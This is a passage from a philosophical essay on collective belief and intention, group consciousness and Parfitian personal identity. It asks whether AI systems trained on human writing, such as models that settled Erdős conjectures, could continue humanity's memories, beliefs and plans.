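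This has led some philosophers to doubt that Gilbert is describing belief. People can commit to defending a position because it is convenient, but nobody can come to believe something for that reason. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces the worry to Gilbert's description of a joint commitment as a commitment to *doing* something as a body, and looks for another way to understand it. Shokri, who also rejects the simple summative view, holds that a group's belief depends on what its members believe in light of the group's own considerations. Suppose most of a museum's curators privately suspect that a vase is a forgery, but the evidence the museum's rules admit suggests that it is genuine. On Shokri's account, the museum can believe that the vase is genuine if enough curators believe that the museum's considerations support this and that most of their colleagues agree.

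Humanity has trouble meeting the conditions of any of these views. The closest it has come to a joint commitment by everyone may be the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Forty-eight governments voted for it, none voted against it and eight abstained, but hundreds of millions of people under colonial rule had no delegates of their own. Gilbert thinks that populations as large as nations can be jointly committed, but most people have never expressed readiness to believe anything together with everyone else alive, and many would not know how to.

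### The discursive dilemma

The strongest argument that groups can have attitudes of their own begins with a problem about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant has broken a contract. They all accept that she is liable (R) if and only if she did a certain thing (P) and her contract obliged her not to do it (Q). List gives their opinions as follows.

| | P: she did it | Q: she was obliged not to | R: she is liable |
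|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent. Judge 2 thinks that the defendant did the act but had no obligation not to, and Judge 3 thinks that she had the obligation but didn't do the act, so both conclude that she is not liable. Yet if the court takes a majority vote on each question, it will hold that she did the act, that she was obliged not to, and that she is not liable. Together, these holdings contradict a rule that all the judges accept.

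Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*, and it can arise whenever a group must give reasons for its decisions. Christian List and Philip Pettit mention committees that decide on promotions, prizes and contracts. They also proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group wants a procedure that works for any consistent set of opinions its members might have, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, considering only the members' opinions on that question. When the questions are logically connected, as they are in this trial, no such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent.

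The group must therefore give something up. The court could vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable, but then it would have no agreed reasons to offer. Or it could vote on P and Q and derive its verdict from the results, which would make her liable even though two of the three judges think she isn't. In that case, the court's view on liability has to be worked out from its other judgments, because counting the judges' opinions on liability gives the wrong answer. List and Pettit infer from this that a group with a procedure for staying consistent can have attitudes of its own.

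A sceptic can point out that the verdict still follows from six votes and a rule for combining them. List and Pettit accept that what a group thinks depends entirely on its members and how they are organized. A reductionist about persons should not be disturbed by this, since Anna's beliefs also depend entirely on smaller things and how they are organized. The more serious doubt is whether anyone needs to refer to the court's attitude to explain what happens afterwards. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a way to test this by looking at how US Supreme Court decisions influence later judges. In a discursive dilemma, only a minority of the justices support some of the Court's official premises. If later judges gave these premises as much weight as rationales that a majority had supported, that would be evidence that the Court has a mind of its own. If they gave more weight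 to the majority-supported rationales, we could explain the Court's influence by referring to the justices.

The dilemma also arises over time, where it bears directly on psychological connectedness. Suppose the Aral Sea authority has three commissioners. In 2110 two of them vote never to charge farmers for water. In 2112 a different pair votes to line the canals with concrete. By 2114 the authority can afford both only if it closes its research station. The commissioner who voted for both measures wants to close it. Each of the others would rather drop the measure he opposed and keep the station open, so a majority is against closure. If the authority treats its earlier decisions as binding, it will close the station anyway. If all the commissioners retire soon afterwards and their replacements also consider themselves bound by those decisions, the authority will have kept an intention from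 one decade to the next through a complete change of members, much as Anna kept her intention to become a doctor.

Humanity has no such procedure. Worldwide polls could find majorities in favour of two claims and against a third that follows from them, and nobody would be responsible for resolving the contradiction.

### Intention, from a firm to humanity

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, defines an agent functionally, as something with states that represent its surroundings, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A thermostat almost satisfies this definition, but we can explain thermostats more simply without treating them as agents. The people who happen to be in a supermarket do not satisfy it, but List thinks many firms, courts and states do. His main reason is that some of our best social science theories, such as the economic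 theory of the firm, treat these groups as agents, and he thinks we should normally believe in the things our best theories refer to.

Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent with its own intentions. Two people who carry a piano downstairs have a joint intention, but there is no third agent who also intends to move it. A firm that intends to open a factory is different. Its board passes a resolution, its officers have the job of carrying it out, and its accountants will notice if they don't. The firm can keep this intention even if everyone involved is replaced. States are less unified, and two ministries may work against each other for years, but there are usually rules that determine whose decision counts as the state's.

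Humanity seems to have formed an intention to eradicate smallpox and carried it out. In 1959 the World Health Assembly, where government delegates vote, resolved to eradicate the disease, and in 1966 it approved a much more intensive programme. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the Assembly declared that smallpox was gone. The intention lasted two decades, during which many of the delegates, officials and vaccinators were replaced.

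The intention was less clearly humanity's. The People's Republic of China had more than a fifth of the world's population, but it had no seat in the Assembly until 1972 and got rid of smallpox through its own campaign. Many of the villagers who reported cases or were vaccinated had never heard of the plan. It seems more accurate to say that the World Health Organization formed an intention, that many governments formed similar ones, and that together they succeeded. Schwenkenbecher allows for something like this in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, where she argues that people can act jointly without making up a collective agent.

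The protection of the ozone layer is better evidence that humanity can be an agent. Scientists found that certain industrial gases were destroying the layer, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out, and by 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The world's governments all shared a belief, a goal and an action. Some people opposed the treaty or had never heard of it, but the same is true of citizens whenever a state acts. The United States went to the moon even though many Americans opposed going, so it seems arbitrary to deny that humanity saved the ozone layer.

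The best reply is that humanity's decisions, unlike a state's, are not connected to one another. Each treaty deals with one subject, and no general procedure makes it consistent with the others. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced the banned gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but strongly warm the climate. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol included hydrofluorocarbons among the gases whose emissions rich countries agreed to cut, but governments did not agree to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol until 2016. A firm whose departments contradicted each other for nineteen years would still be a firm, but someone in it would be responsible for resolving the contradiction. Humanity had only its governments, which could choose whether to negotiate.

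In *Collective Wisdom*, List calls groups that can form coherent judgments and track the truth *proto-agents*. He says a well-organized expert panel might be one, but a random crowd of pedestrians is not. Humanity seems to fall between the panel and the crowd. On a few subjects it is sometimes organized well enough to be something like an agent, but it has no views or plans in general.

Some philosophers think that humanity can have obligations even if it isn't an agent. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, argues that when no existing agent could have prevented a harm, but people could have formed one that could, those people can have a collective obligation and rightly feel a kind of collective regret. *Abilities and Obligations* (2022) argues that groups that are not agents can have abilities, but that those as large as humanity cannot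 have obligations, because obligations are meant to guide action. Even if Wringe is right, this does little to support the collective reading. People might be to blame for failing to create an agent, but an agent that never existed cannot have formed an intention for AI successors to carry out.

The prospects would improve if humans set up a common decision procedure before any successors took over. The successors might also be better organized than we are. List (2021) treats group agents and artificial intelligence as parallel cases, since both involve agents other than individual human beings. A civilization of AI systems with a single decision procedure could be a much clearer case of an agent than humanity is. But if humanity had formed no intentions, such a civilization could at most carry out those of particular governments, institutions and people.

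### Could a group be conscious?

On List's account, group agents can believe and intend without having any experiences. Overgaard and Salice (2021) disagree in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*. They argue that a state is a belief only if whoever has it is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgment, so if groups are not conscious, they do not literally believe anything. A functionalist like List can reject this condition, but it shows why the collective reading would be easier to defend if groups could be conscious.

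Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should think some groups of people are probably conscious. Materialists think that we are conscious because of how the matter in us is organized. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine intelligent squid near the star Sirius whose thousand tentacles contain most of their brains. The tentacles can detach and keep exchanging light signals, and the squid talk, write philosophy and report a single stream of experience. He also imagines creatures like woolly mammoths that discuss Shakespeare, although their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. It would be hard to justify denying that these creatures are conscious just because they are in pieces or made of smaller animals. Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, which implies that consciousness does not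 require much intelligence.

The United States seems to have the remaining features. It monitors itself through its census, defends itself, pursues goals and negotiates with other countries. Its members also exchange an enormous amount of information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, or about 100 trillion connections in total. The United States has about 300 million people, with about 100 million light receptors in each eye. Schwitzgebel estimates that if even a three-hundredth of what stimulates these receptors counts as information from other people, the number of connections is also about 100 trillion.

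Many people will think that Schwitzgebel's conclusion refutes his argument. *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010) reports evidence that the intuition that groups have no experiences is partly culture-specific. Schwitzgebel says that he may have shown that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to explain why it isn't, or given us a reason to distrust grand theories of consciousness.

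David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mainly from its members' abilities and only slightly from the relations between members. Schwitzgebel replies that much of a brain's work may also happen within specialized subsystems that then share their results.

List makes a similar objection more precise by using integrated information theory, a controversial theory on which a system's degree of consciousness depends on a quantity called Φ. To estimate Φ, one divides the system into the two parts that depend least on each other. If even these parts depend heavily on each other, Φ is high. List thinks Φ must be low in real groups because large organizations consist of fairly self-contained units, a board would still function to some extent if half of its members behaved randomly, and individual people do most of the thinking. His argument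 would work even if high Φ were only necessary for consciousness and not sufficient, but anyone who rejects the theory can ignore it.

Other critics appeal to an *anti-nesting principle*, on which one conscious being cannot be part of another. Schwitzgebel objects that, on this principle, you would cease to be conscious if a tiny conscious creature took over the work of one of your neurons, even though you would behave exactly as before. François Kammerer avoids this objection in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015) by restricting the principle. Roughly, his version says that a whole is not conscious if it acts as though it were conscious only because some of its parts consciously think about the whole. The insects in the mammoths' heads never think about the mammoths, so the mammoths can be conscious. Americans do think about the United States,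 and it would not behave as it does if they didn't, so on this principle it is not conscious.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers with the story of Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and monitors its video feeds from an ocean trench. On Monday he knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it but keeps monitoring out of habit. On Wednesday he is depressed and continues only because he doesn't want to let the group down, and on Thursday he feels better. If Kammerer's principle applies whenever someone needs the thought of the group to keep going, then the group loses its experience of the trench on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday, although its behaviour never changes. Kammerer could set a stricter standard for what counts as needing the thought, but Schwitzgebel suspects that it would be almost impossible for any group to meet.

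These arguments give little support to the idea that humanity has mental states. Schwitzgebel doubts that his description of the rich behaviour of the United States also applies to humanity as a whole, which has no others of its kind to threaten, trade with or talk to. Kammerer's principle would also have an odd consequence for the collective reading. The more people deliberately acted for humanity as a whole, and so gave it something like intentions, the stronger the reason to deny that it was conscious.

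### Links without an owner

As a reductionist, Parfit thought we could in principle describe everything in a person's life without saying that anyone has the experiences in it. If Relation R does not need an owner beyond its links, there seems to be no reason why the links between Ines, her students and the AI systems they taught should need one. The generational reading therefore needs only the memories, beliefs and intentions of individuals, and can allow that humanity has no mind of its own.

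Parfit does not draw this inference. It removes one objection to the generational reading, but it does not show that links between different people amount to something like survival. Jane has one of Paul's memories, but this hardly makes her his survivor. Similarly, Ines's students learn from her only a small part of what she would have kept herself.

The generational reading also leaves out whatever belongs to groups but not to their members. If AI systems each inherited the beliefs of one of the three judges, most of the systems would think that the defendant was not liable, whereas systems that inherited the court's official judgments would think that she was. Chains between individuals lead only to the first result. They would also lose any plan that an institution adopts but few of its members support. Less is lost when people share a goal. Many vaccinators shared the aim of eradicating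 smallpox, for example, so their successors could take up that aim from each of them.

It is also harder to say which of humanity's beliefs and aims have survived. Anna may have mixed feelings about becoming a doctor, but eventually she applies to medical school or she doesn't. If half of humanity thinks it wrong to eat animals and the other half does not, successors who learned from either half would be connected to humanity by the same kind of links, even if they built very different worlds. A group with a decision procedure could say which successors were carrying out its intentions.

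On the collective reading, humanity itself might also benefit from having successors or lose by having none. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* defends the view that groups can have well-being, against the widely accepted view that only conscious beings can. On the generational reading, only individuals can benefit or lose. It may matter to Ines that someone will finish her survey, and to her students that theirs will not be the last generation to care about the sea. But Parfit's moderate claim was about the reason each of us has to care about his or her own future, and the future of a chain of separate people is not any one person's own future.

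## Which memories, beliefs and intentions could pass from humans to AI

On the generational reading, humanity's continuity with any AI successors would begin with what the first artificial systems took from human beings. In Parfit's theory, one kind of direct connection can exist without the others. A child can take on her grandmother's politics without having any of her memories, and an executor can carry out a dead man's wishes without sharing his opinions. Artificial systems might also have some kinds of connection to humans and not others.

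Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the obvious systems to examine. Developers train them largely on human writing, and some can now work on a problem for days without help.

### How human material gets into a model

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each piece of an enormous body of text from what came before, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Each text leaves a faint trace in the weights rather than a stored copy. All the other texts alter the same weights, and usually only passages that occur many times can be reproduced word for word. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare the result to a compressed image that has lost some of its detail.

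In *fine-tuning*, developers continue training the program on a smaller set of chosen material, such as good answers that people have written for the purpose. They also hire people to rate the program's answers, then train it further to make the kind of answer the raters prefer more likely. Farrell and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of people do this work. The ratings pass on what some people like, whereas pretraining mostly passes on what people happened to write down.

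Some developers also write statements of the values they want a model to have. They can train the model on such a statement or add it to the text the model receives before each conversation. Conversation memory works much like the second method, with software saving notes about a user and adding them to the model's input later. The weights don't change, and deleting a note removes whatever it contained.

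Suppose Ines, the hydrologist who worked on refilling the Aral Sea, kept a diary. If the diary were one of many millions of documents in pretraining, a model might pick up almost nothing distinctively hers. If her students fine-tuned a model on the diary alone, it might write as she did and give her opinions on canals. They could also give the model a document setting out her principles, or let it look things up in the diary. In each case, the model's output would depend to some extent on what Ines thought. Researchers can sometimes detect this dependence. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to particular texts and their authors.

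### Memories of experiences

Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) begins with the fact that memory gives people a kind of access to their own pasts that they do not have to anyone else's. Quasi-memory, which Parfit adopted from Shoemaker, is this kind of access without the assumption that the past is one's own.

Suppose Ines wrote in her diary that the salt crust gave way under her boots as she walked across the dry seabed. A model trained on the diary might produce a first-person account of the crust giving way. Ines did have this experience, and the account depends on it, since she would have written something else if the crust had held. Whether training is the right kind of cause is a further question. Parfit's definition of q-memory, as Lee quotes it in *q-Memory (Parfit)*, also requires a belief that seems in itself like a memory. The account is poor evidence of such a belief,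 because a model trained on a novel could describe the heroine's walk just as vividly, whether or not it experienced anything.

If Ines lost her memory in old age and read the diary, she would learn that she walked on the seabed, that the crust broke and that she laughed. She could even learn the pages by heart. But unless reading them brought back her memory of the walk, she would know about it only as a biographer would. If the diary cannot give Ines a quasi-memory of her own walk, it is hard to see how training on the same pages could give one to a model.

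Her granddaughter Rosa, who heard the story at six, is a harder case. Children picture the stories they hear, and at forty Rosa may seem to see the white ground and be unsure whether she was there. Her apparent memory depends on Ines's walk, and it feels to her like remembering. But the seabed in her mind looks like a beach she used to visit, and the feeling of the ground giving way comes from a frozen puddle. Rosa has a belief about Ines's experience and has filled it in with her own experiences. A model trained only on text could fill it in only with what people have written about beaches and puddles.

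It matters little that Rosa got the story from a person and the model got it from a document, because culture always passes from one mind to another through something that is not a mind, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration (Shalizi 2025). Rosa received only sounds, but she could understand more from them than a model can from the diary because she had already walked on things that broke.

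An upload could have much more than this. If technicians copied the traces that the walk had left in Ines's brain, the resulting mind would be related to her walk as Jane is to Paul's view of the lightning over Venice. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could have such a memory-like relation to another person's past. Morgan thinks Shoemaker's idea of this relation is a mistake. Marya Schechtman holds that a memory's content depends partly on its place in a person's whole psychology, so some of that content must be lost when the memory moves into a different one. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that amnesia and multiple personality disorder make this account of memory implausible.

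Schechtman's view counts less against the upload's claim to remember than against Jane's, because the upload receives Ines's whole psychology along with the apparent memory of the walk. It counts most against a trained model, which receives a few pages of Ines's writing among pages by millions of strangers. *Further thoughts on memory* favours a different theory, on which the content of a mental state depends on how its owner is related to the surrounding physical and social world. On this theory, a model's sentences might be about that seabed, since they descend from the words of someone who stood on it. But that wouldn't be enough to make them memories, since a biography of Ines is also about the seabed and has no memories.

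John McDowell has argued that theories of personal identity that use newer accounts of memory are still open to Butler's charge of circularity. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) defends these theories against his argument. The generational reading does not depend on this dispute, because it does not require Rosa or the model to be Ines. It requires only some real connection between them, and for models that connection is more likely to be belief than memory.

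### Beliefs

Ines told Rosa that the Aral Sea dried up, and Rosa now believes it. A model that has learned this from Ines's diary can state it, draw conclusions from it and correct someone who denies it. Whether the model believes it depends on what a belief is. Functionalists think a state is a belief because of what causes it and what it leads its owner to think and do, whatever the state is made of. Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that if some of a model's internal states play the same role as our beliefs, the model has beliefs. Critics have called language models *stochastic parrots*, meaning they string words together by probability without understanding them. Sekatskaya replies that this confuses the task a model is trained on with how it comes to perform that task. If the most efficient way to predict text about the world is to build an internal model of the world, training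 may produce one.

Sekatskaya's most recent evidence is a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues of a feature of advanced models known as *J-space*. They found that separate parts of a model handled routine matters such as grammar, while difficult multi-step reasoning passed through a shared internal workspace. The researchers could decode some of the ideas in this workspace, and its contents influenced the model's text before the model began writing it. Sekatskaya compares it with a similar workspace that some neuroscientists think the human brain uses.

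If this finding holds up, the model does more than produce fluent output, because something inside it serves some of the functions that thoughts serve in us. Sekatskaya calls the result decisive. It does seem to show that an internal state can steer an answer, but Anna's belief that she should become a doctor lasted for decades, through many changes of subject.

There is also evidence that some opinions we might attribute to a model are easy to change. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on unsolved math problems. The model made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to phrase their requests so that it would treat the problem as easier than it was, and in January 2026 they got a new solution this way. If the model had an opinion about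 how hard the problem was, that opinion came from their prompt.

People's beliefs about a problem can also affect whether they solve it. As a student in 1939, the statistician George Dantzig solved two open problems because he arrived late to a lecture and mistook them for homework. When he learned the truth, he changed his opinion of the problems and kept the new one for the rest of his life. By contrast, in a new conversation with no stored notes, GPT-5.2 would have started again with only what it had learned in training.

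### Plans and lasting memory

Sekatskaya accepts that the main thing AI systems lack is lasting memory. She says a real digital agent would need a memory that carried its beliefs, intentions and dispositions from one occasion to another. She follows Beckmann and Butlin (2026), who think that the best candidate for a subject with mental states is the instance of the model that runs in one conversation, rather than the hardware or the weights. Within that conversation, the system carries information and intentions from one piece of text to the next, so there may be strong connectedness in Parfit's sense. Two conversations with the same model share its knowledge and manner, but neither continues the other.

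Some models can now keep to a plan for a long time within one task. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested this on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, had posed or popularized all of them. Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had a to-do list, a memory that lasted for the whole attempt, and the ability to delegate work to subagents.

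A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, after 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models settled none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra settled five conjectures in all, and that all the attempts cost over $220,000. One of the successful attempts took 84 hours.

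A functionalist has good reason to say that the system formed an aim and kept it for three and a half days of work. They could say this even if the to-do list and the memory belonged to the surrounding software, since people also write lists, and on an earlier set of conjectures adding them had not changed how many problems a model solved.

More importantly, Astra's aim ended with each attempt. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, using three distinct arguments, and proved another in all four. Only one answer was provable in each case, so a reliable mathematician would reach it every time, even without a belief that lasted between attempts. A person who had disproved the conjecture once would not have needed to do so again. Astra disproved it six times because nothing it learned in one attempt was available in the next.

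### The view that models are not minds

Farrell and colleagues, including the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, think it is a mistake to look for beliefs and plans in large AI models, which they see as a cultural and social technology like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, but the price itself has no knowledge. A language model similarly summarizes much human writing and lets people reorganize it in new ways. They think we talk about models as if they were agents for the same reason that we tell stories about Hercules and Peter Rabbit, because it is hard to think about large impersonal systems in any other way.

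Some researchers argue that an intelligent agent can perceive a changing world, revise its beliefs as evidence comes in, and set itself new goals. They say large models have no conception of truth or falsity and just sample and generate text, which is why the models so often make things up. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

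If this is right, the apparent links from humans to a model are links from humans to other humans. Ines's diary would reach Rosa through the model, as it might have reached her through a library. The chain would break when the last human reader died, even if a civilization of such systems went on maintaining the records.

Their objection applies only to the models they describe. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day seek the truth as people do, since human brains can. When their article appeared in March 2025, they thought such systems were a long way off.

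The Erdős results make part of their argument harder to accept. A system that works for fifteen hours and discards its failed attempts until it has a correct proof of something nobody knew is behaving as if the difference between true and false mattered. Even if the proof checker supplies the standard of truth and the model only produces candidates, as they could reply, there are far too many possible proofs for random guessing to find one, so the model must contain something that guides the search. Their point about goals is stronger. People chose the 68 conjectures, set the budget and told the models what to do, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

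### A dead man's problems

Erdős called one of these conjectures "perhaps my first serious problem". It dates from 1931, when he was eighteen, and concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member of such a set can be. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also qualifies, and its largest member is smaller. Starting from 1 and doubling each time gives a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős conjectured that no set could improve on this by more than a fixed factor. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any factor, some set does better.

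Both the question and the wish for an answer came from Erdős. His 1979 paper *On the Combinatorial Problems Which I Would Most Like to See Solved* includes a version of this problem. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website, contributors to a Google project translated many of them into Lean, and Epoch AI gave them to Astra. A causal chain therefore connects Erdős's curiosity as a young man in 1931 to the proof in 2026. If a distant civilization that had never heard of Erdős had settled the same question, it would have produced the answer he wanted without carrying out his intention.

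It is less clear that Astra carried out any of Erdős's intentions. People can intend only what they might do themselves. Erdős intended to work on his problems, and he did, but he could only hope that others would solve them after his death. He encouraged them by offering money, often for "a proof or disproof", so Astra's counterexample is what he asked for, although it shows that his conjecture was wrong. In another case he and two colleagues had suspected that graphs of a certain kind exist, and Astra proved that they do not, which fulfilled his wish for an answer but contradicted his belief.

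Erdős's intention to pay the prizes he had offered has clearly passed to other people. According to the Combinatorics Foundation's *Erdős Problems*, the foundation will honour a reward, within reason, if Erdős offered it in print and a peer-reviewed journal has published the solution. It has no legal duty to do so, and the people who run it pay only because Erdős promised to. Astra, by contrast, had a statement to prove or disprove, and the task would have been the same if a computer had generated the statement at random.

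Anna at 50 practises medicine without thinking about what she wanted at 20, and she is still carrying out her early decision. Requiring Astra to respect Erdős may therefore seem too strict, as long as his aim caused its own. But Anna also kept the concerns that led to her decision, or at least replaced them gradually with others, whereas Astra received one question without any of Erdős's reasons for asking it.

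Those reasons went beyond wanting to know the answers. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs* quotes Erdős as saying that some problems are like marshmallows, which give a few moments of pleasure, and others are like acorns, from which an oak can grow. A good solution leads to new ideas, which lead to new problems. In his 1979 paper he says that a subject needs challenging unsolved problems that are "not quite hopeless" to stay alive. His project, if he had one, was to keep mathematics growing in this way.

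Humans have done most of this part of the work so far. On 20 May 2026, before the Epoch test, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved on the result. Bloom and three others then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Bloom has also reworked Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture into a form he finds more natural, and he and Adamczewski say that human experts have only begun to understand the new proofs.

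But other mathematicians have lost interest. Noga Alon, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. The supply of open problems is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the 68 conjectures, lists 17 as solved by people or AI as of 29 October. If machines settled all of them and nobody asked new questions, Erdős's questions would be answered, but the activity he cared about would end. AI systems that posed good new problems would continue his project better than ones that only solved the old ones, because they would share some of his concerns.

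### Whether an AI could be one of us

Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that whether a machine that has inherited something from people could be one of us depends on what we are. According to *animalism*, each of us is a human organism. According to the *psychological approach*, each of us is a mind or self, whose conditions for survival differ from the organism's.

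If animalism is true, an AI without a biological body cannot be one of us, however much it knows or resembles us. Sauchelli considers a looser animalism that would include later biological species if they descended from ours and kept certain features, such as language and culture. This would still exclude non-biological machines. Suppose the environment becomes so hostile that people can survive only by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems with artificial parts. They would keep their memories, but on this view humanity would be extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree that humanity had gone extinct in this case.

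Psychological theories differ about which mental states matter, how many of them must continue, what pattern they must form, and what must connect them. Sauchelli's example is a theory that requires consciousness and continuity of memories, intentions, plans and character. Whether an AI could meet these conditions depends on what consciousness requires. If the laws of nature allow consciousness only in biological material, an AI could be one of us only if it contained such material, and writers on AI risk don't usually have such systems in mind. If functionalism is true, the material may not matter. An AI with the right mental states, connected in the right way, could then be one of us, and a future in which only such systems survived need not count as our extinction. Sauchelli adds that it might still be a catastrophe, depending on how it came about. He imagines AI systems that tried to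 save *Homo sapiens* from an environmental disaster and failed.

He does not believe that current AI systems are any of us, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. He thinks they might deserve moral consideration anyway, as some animals do.

Like Bostrom's definition of humanity, these conditions leave out how an AI is related to us. On the functionalist version, a conscious machine built by aliens could apparently meet them without inheriting anything from humans. But the AI systems that finished Ines's survey did inherit something from her, even if they aren't conscious, whatever that inheritance is worth without consciousness.

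Sauchelli points out that if our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that broke the causal chains behind everyone's memories could be an existential risk. Suppose that a virus erased all personal memories overnight but left people able to talk, reason and learn. On a strict memory theory, none of the previous day's people would have survived, even though every human body would still be alive. Parfit would not go so far, because he thought that someone with amnesia could keep her character and wishes, but he would agree that everyone had lost a great deal.

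The survivors could recover some of what they had lost from libraries and from language models, which would contain more information about the human past than any human ever knew. But like Ines with her diary, they would learn who they had been without remembering it. This counts against the hope that trained models could preserve humanity's memories, since models that cannot give the survivors their memories back probably do not have those memories themselves.

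The table rates how strongly each kind of link could connect a human child to her parents and grandparents, an uploaded person to the person whose brain was scanned, and a trained model to the people whose writing and judgements shaped it. The ratings are inferences from the evidence and arguments in this section, not ratings given by any philosopher. The ratings for the uploaded person assume that uploading works and that functionalism is true. The ratings for the model apply to the systems of 2026.

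| Kind of link | Human child | Uploaded person | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of experiences | Weak: she hears stories and imagines the rest | Strong: the scan copies the memory traces | Probably none: it can describe an experience that somebody had |
| Beliefs | Moderate: she learns many and keeps some for life | Strong | Wide but disputed: it has learned what millions of people wrote, but may not believe any of it |
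| Intentions | Moderate: she can take up a family project and make it her own | Strong: the person resumes her plans | Weak: it pursues aims that people set, usually for one task |
| Character and values | Moderate: upbringing and genes both contribute | Strong | Weak to moderate: ratings and written statements of values shape its behaviour |
| Ability to carry the links forward in lasting memory | Strong | Strong, if the upload can form new memories | Weak: it depends on stored notes or further training |

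## Whether the way the inheritance comes about matters

A person can learn from her grandmother that the Aral Sea dried up, and a language model can learn the same thing from millions of documents. Parfit counted any cause as the right kind of cause for Relation R, so for him this difference would not matter in itself. But his reasons concern individual people. Someone who cares about humanity's continuity might still care whether a successor acquired human culture through lessons, archives or conquest, or developed an identical culture by accident.

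### Three versions of the psychological criterion

Parfit gives three versions of his psychological criterion of identity, which differ only in what counts as the right kind of cause. The *Narrow* version requires the normal cause, which in people includes the continued existence of the brain. The *Wide* version accepts any reliable cause, and the *Widest* version accepts any cause.

The Narrow version uses words such as "memory" in their ordinary sense. Parfit imagines being knocked unconscious in a climbing accident. His companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall, and years afterwards Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked out. On the Narrow version, his apparent memory is not a memory, because he has it only as a result of what his companion told him. Similarly,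 a man's character can still be continuous if it changes completely through age, experience or his own efforts, but not if someone produces radical and unwanted changes by tampering directly with his brain.

The climber's memory probably would not count even on the Widest version, because the causal chain runs from the shout through the companion's memory to Parfit's, without passing through Parfit's own experience of hearing the shout. "Any cause" still has to mean a cause that leads from the earlier mental state to the later one.

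Parfit thinks both wider versions are better than the Narrow one, and defends them with the example of artificial eyes. Suppose a blind woman receives a lens and a small computer that send her optic nerve the same signals a natural eye would send. What she seems to see matches what is in front of her. This would be just as good as seeing, even if someone insisted that it isn't seeing because it lacks the normal cause.

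"Normal" is also hard to define. *The Diachronic Self* (2014), a dissertation chapter on causal conditions for survival, points out that good eyesight once required good natural eyes, but many people now get it from glasses. If replacing parts of the brain became routine, a believer in the Narrow version would have to say either that the normal cause had changed, which makes survival depend on what is common, or that the practice of an earlier century determines who survives in a later one, which seems parochial.

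### The teletransporter

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by machine. He presses a green button and loses consciousness. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body, and sends the information to Mars by radio, which takes three minutes. There another machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The person who wakes up remembers Parfit's life and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. (In a later part of the story, the machine leaves the original alive, which raises further problems.)

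Some people regard teletransportation to Mars as simply the fastest way to travel. Others, as Parfit says in *The unimportance of identity*, think the traveller would be making a terrible mistake, because the person on Mars would be a mere replica. Sauchelli gives an intuitive reason for the second view. Even if the machine is perfectly reliable, the man on Earth and the man on Mars do not seem to share a body, or even a relevant part of one. Perhaps a person can survive only if enough of the same brain does.

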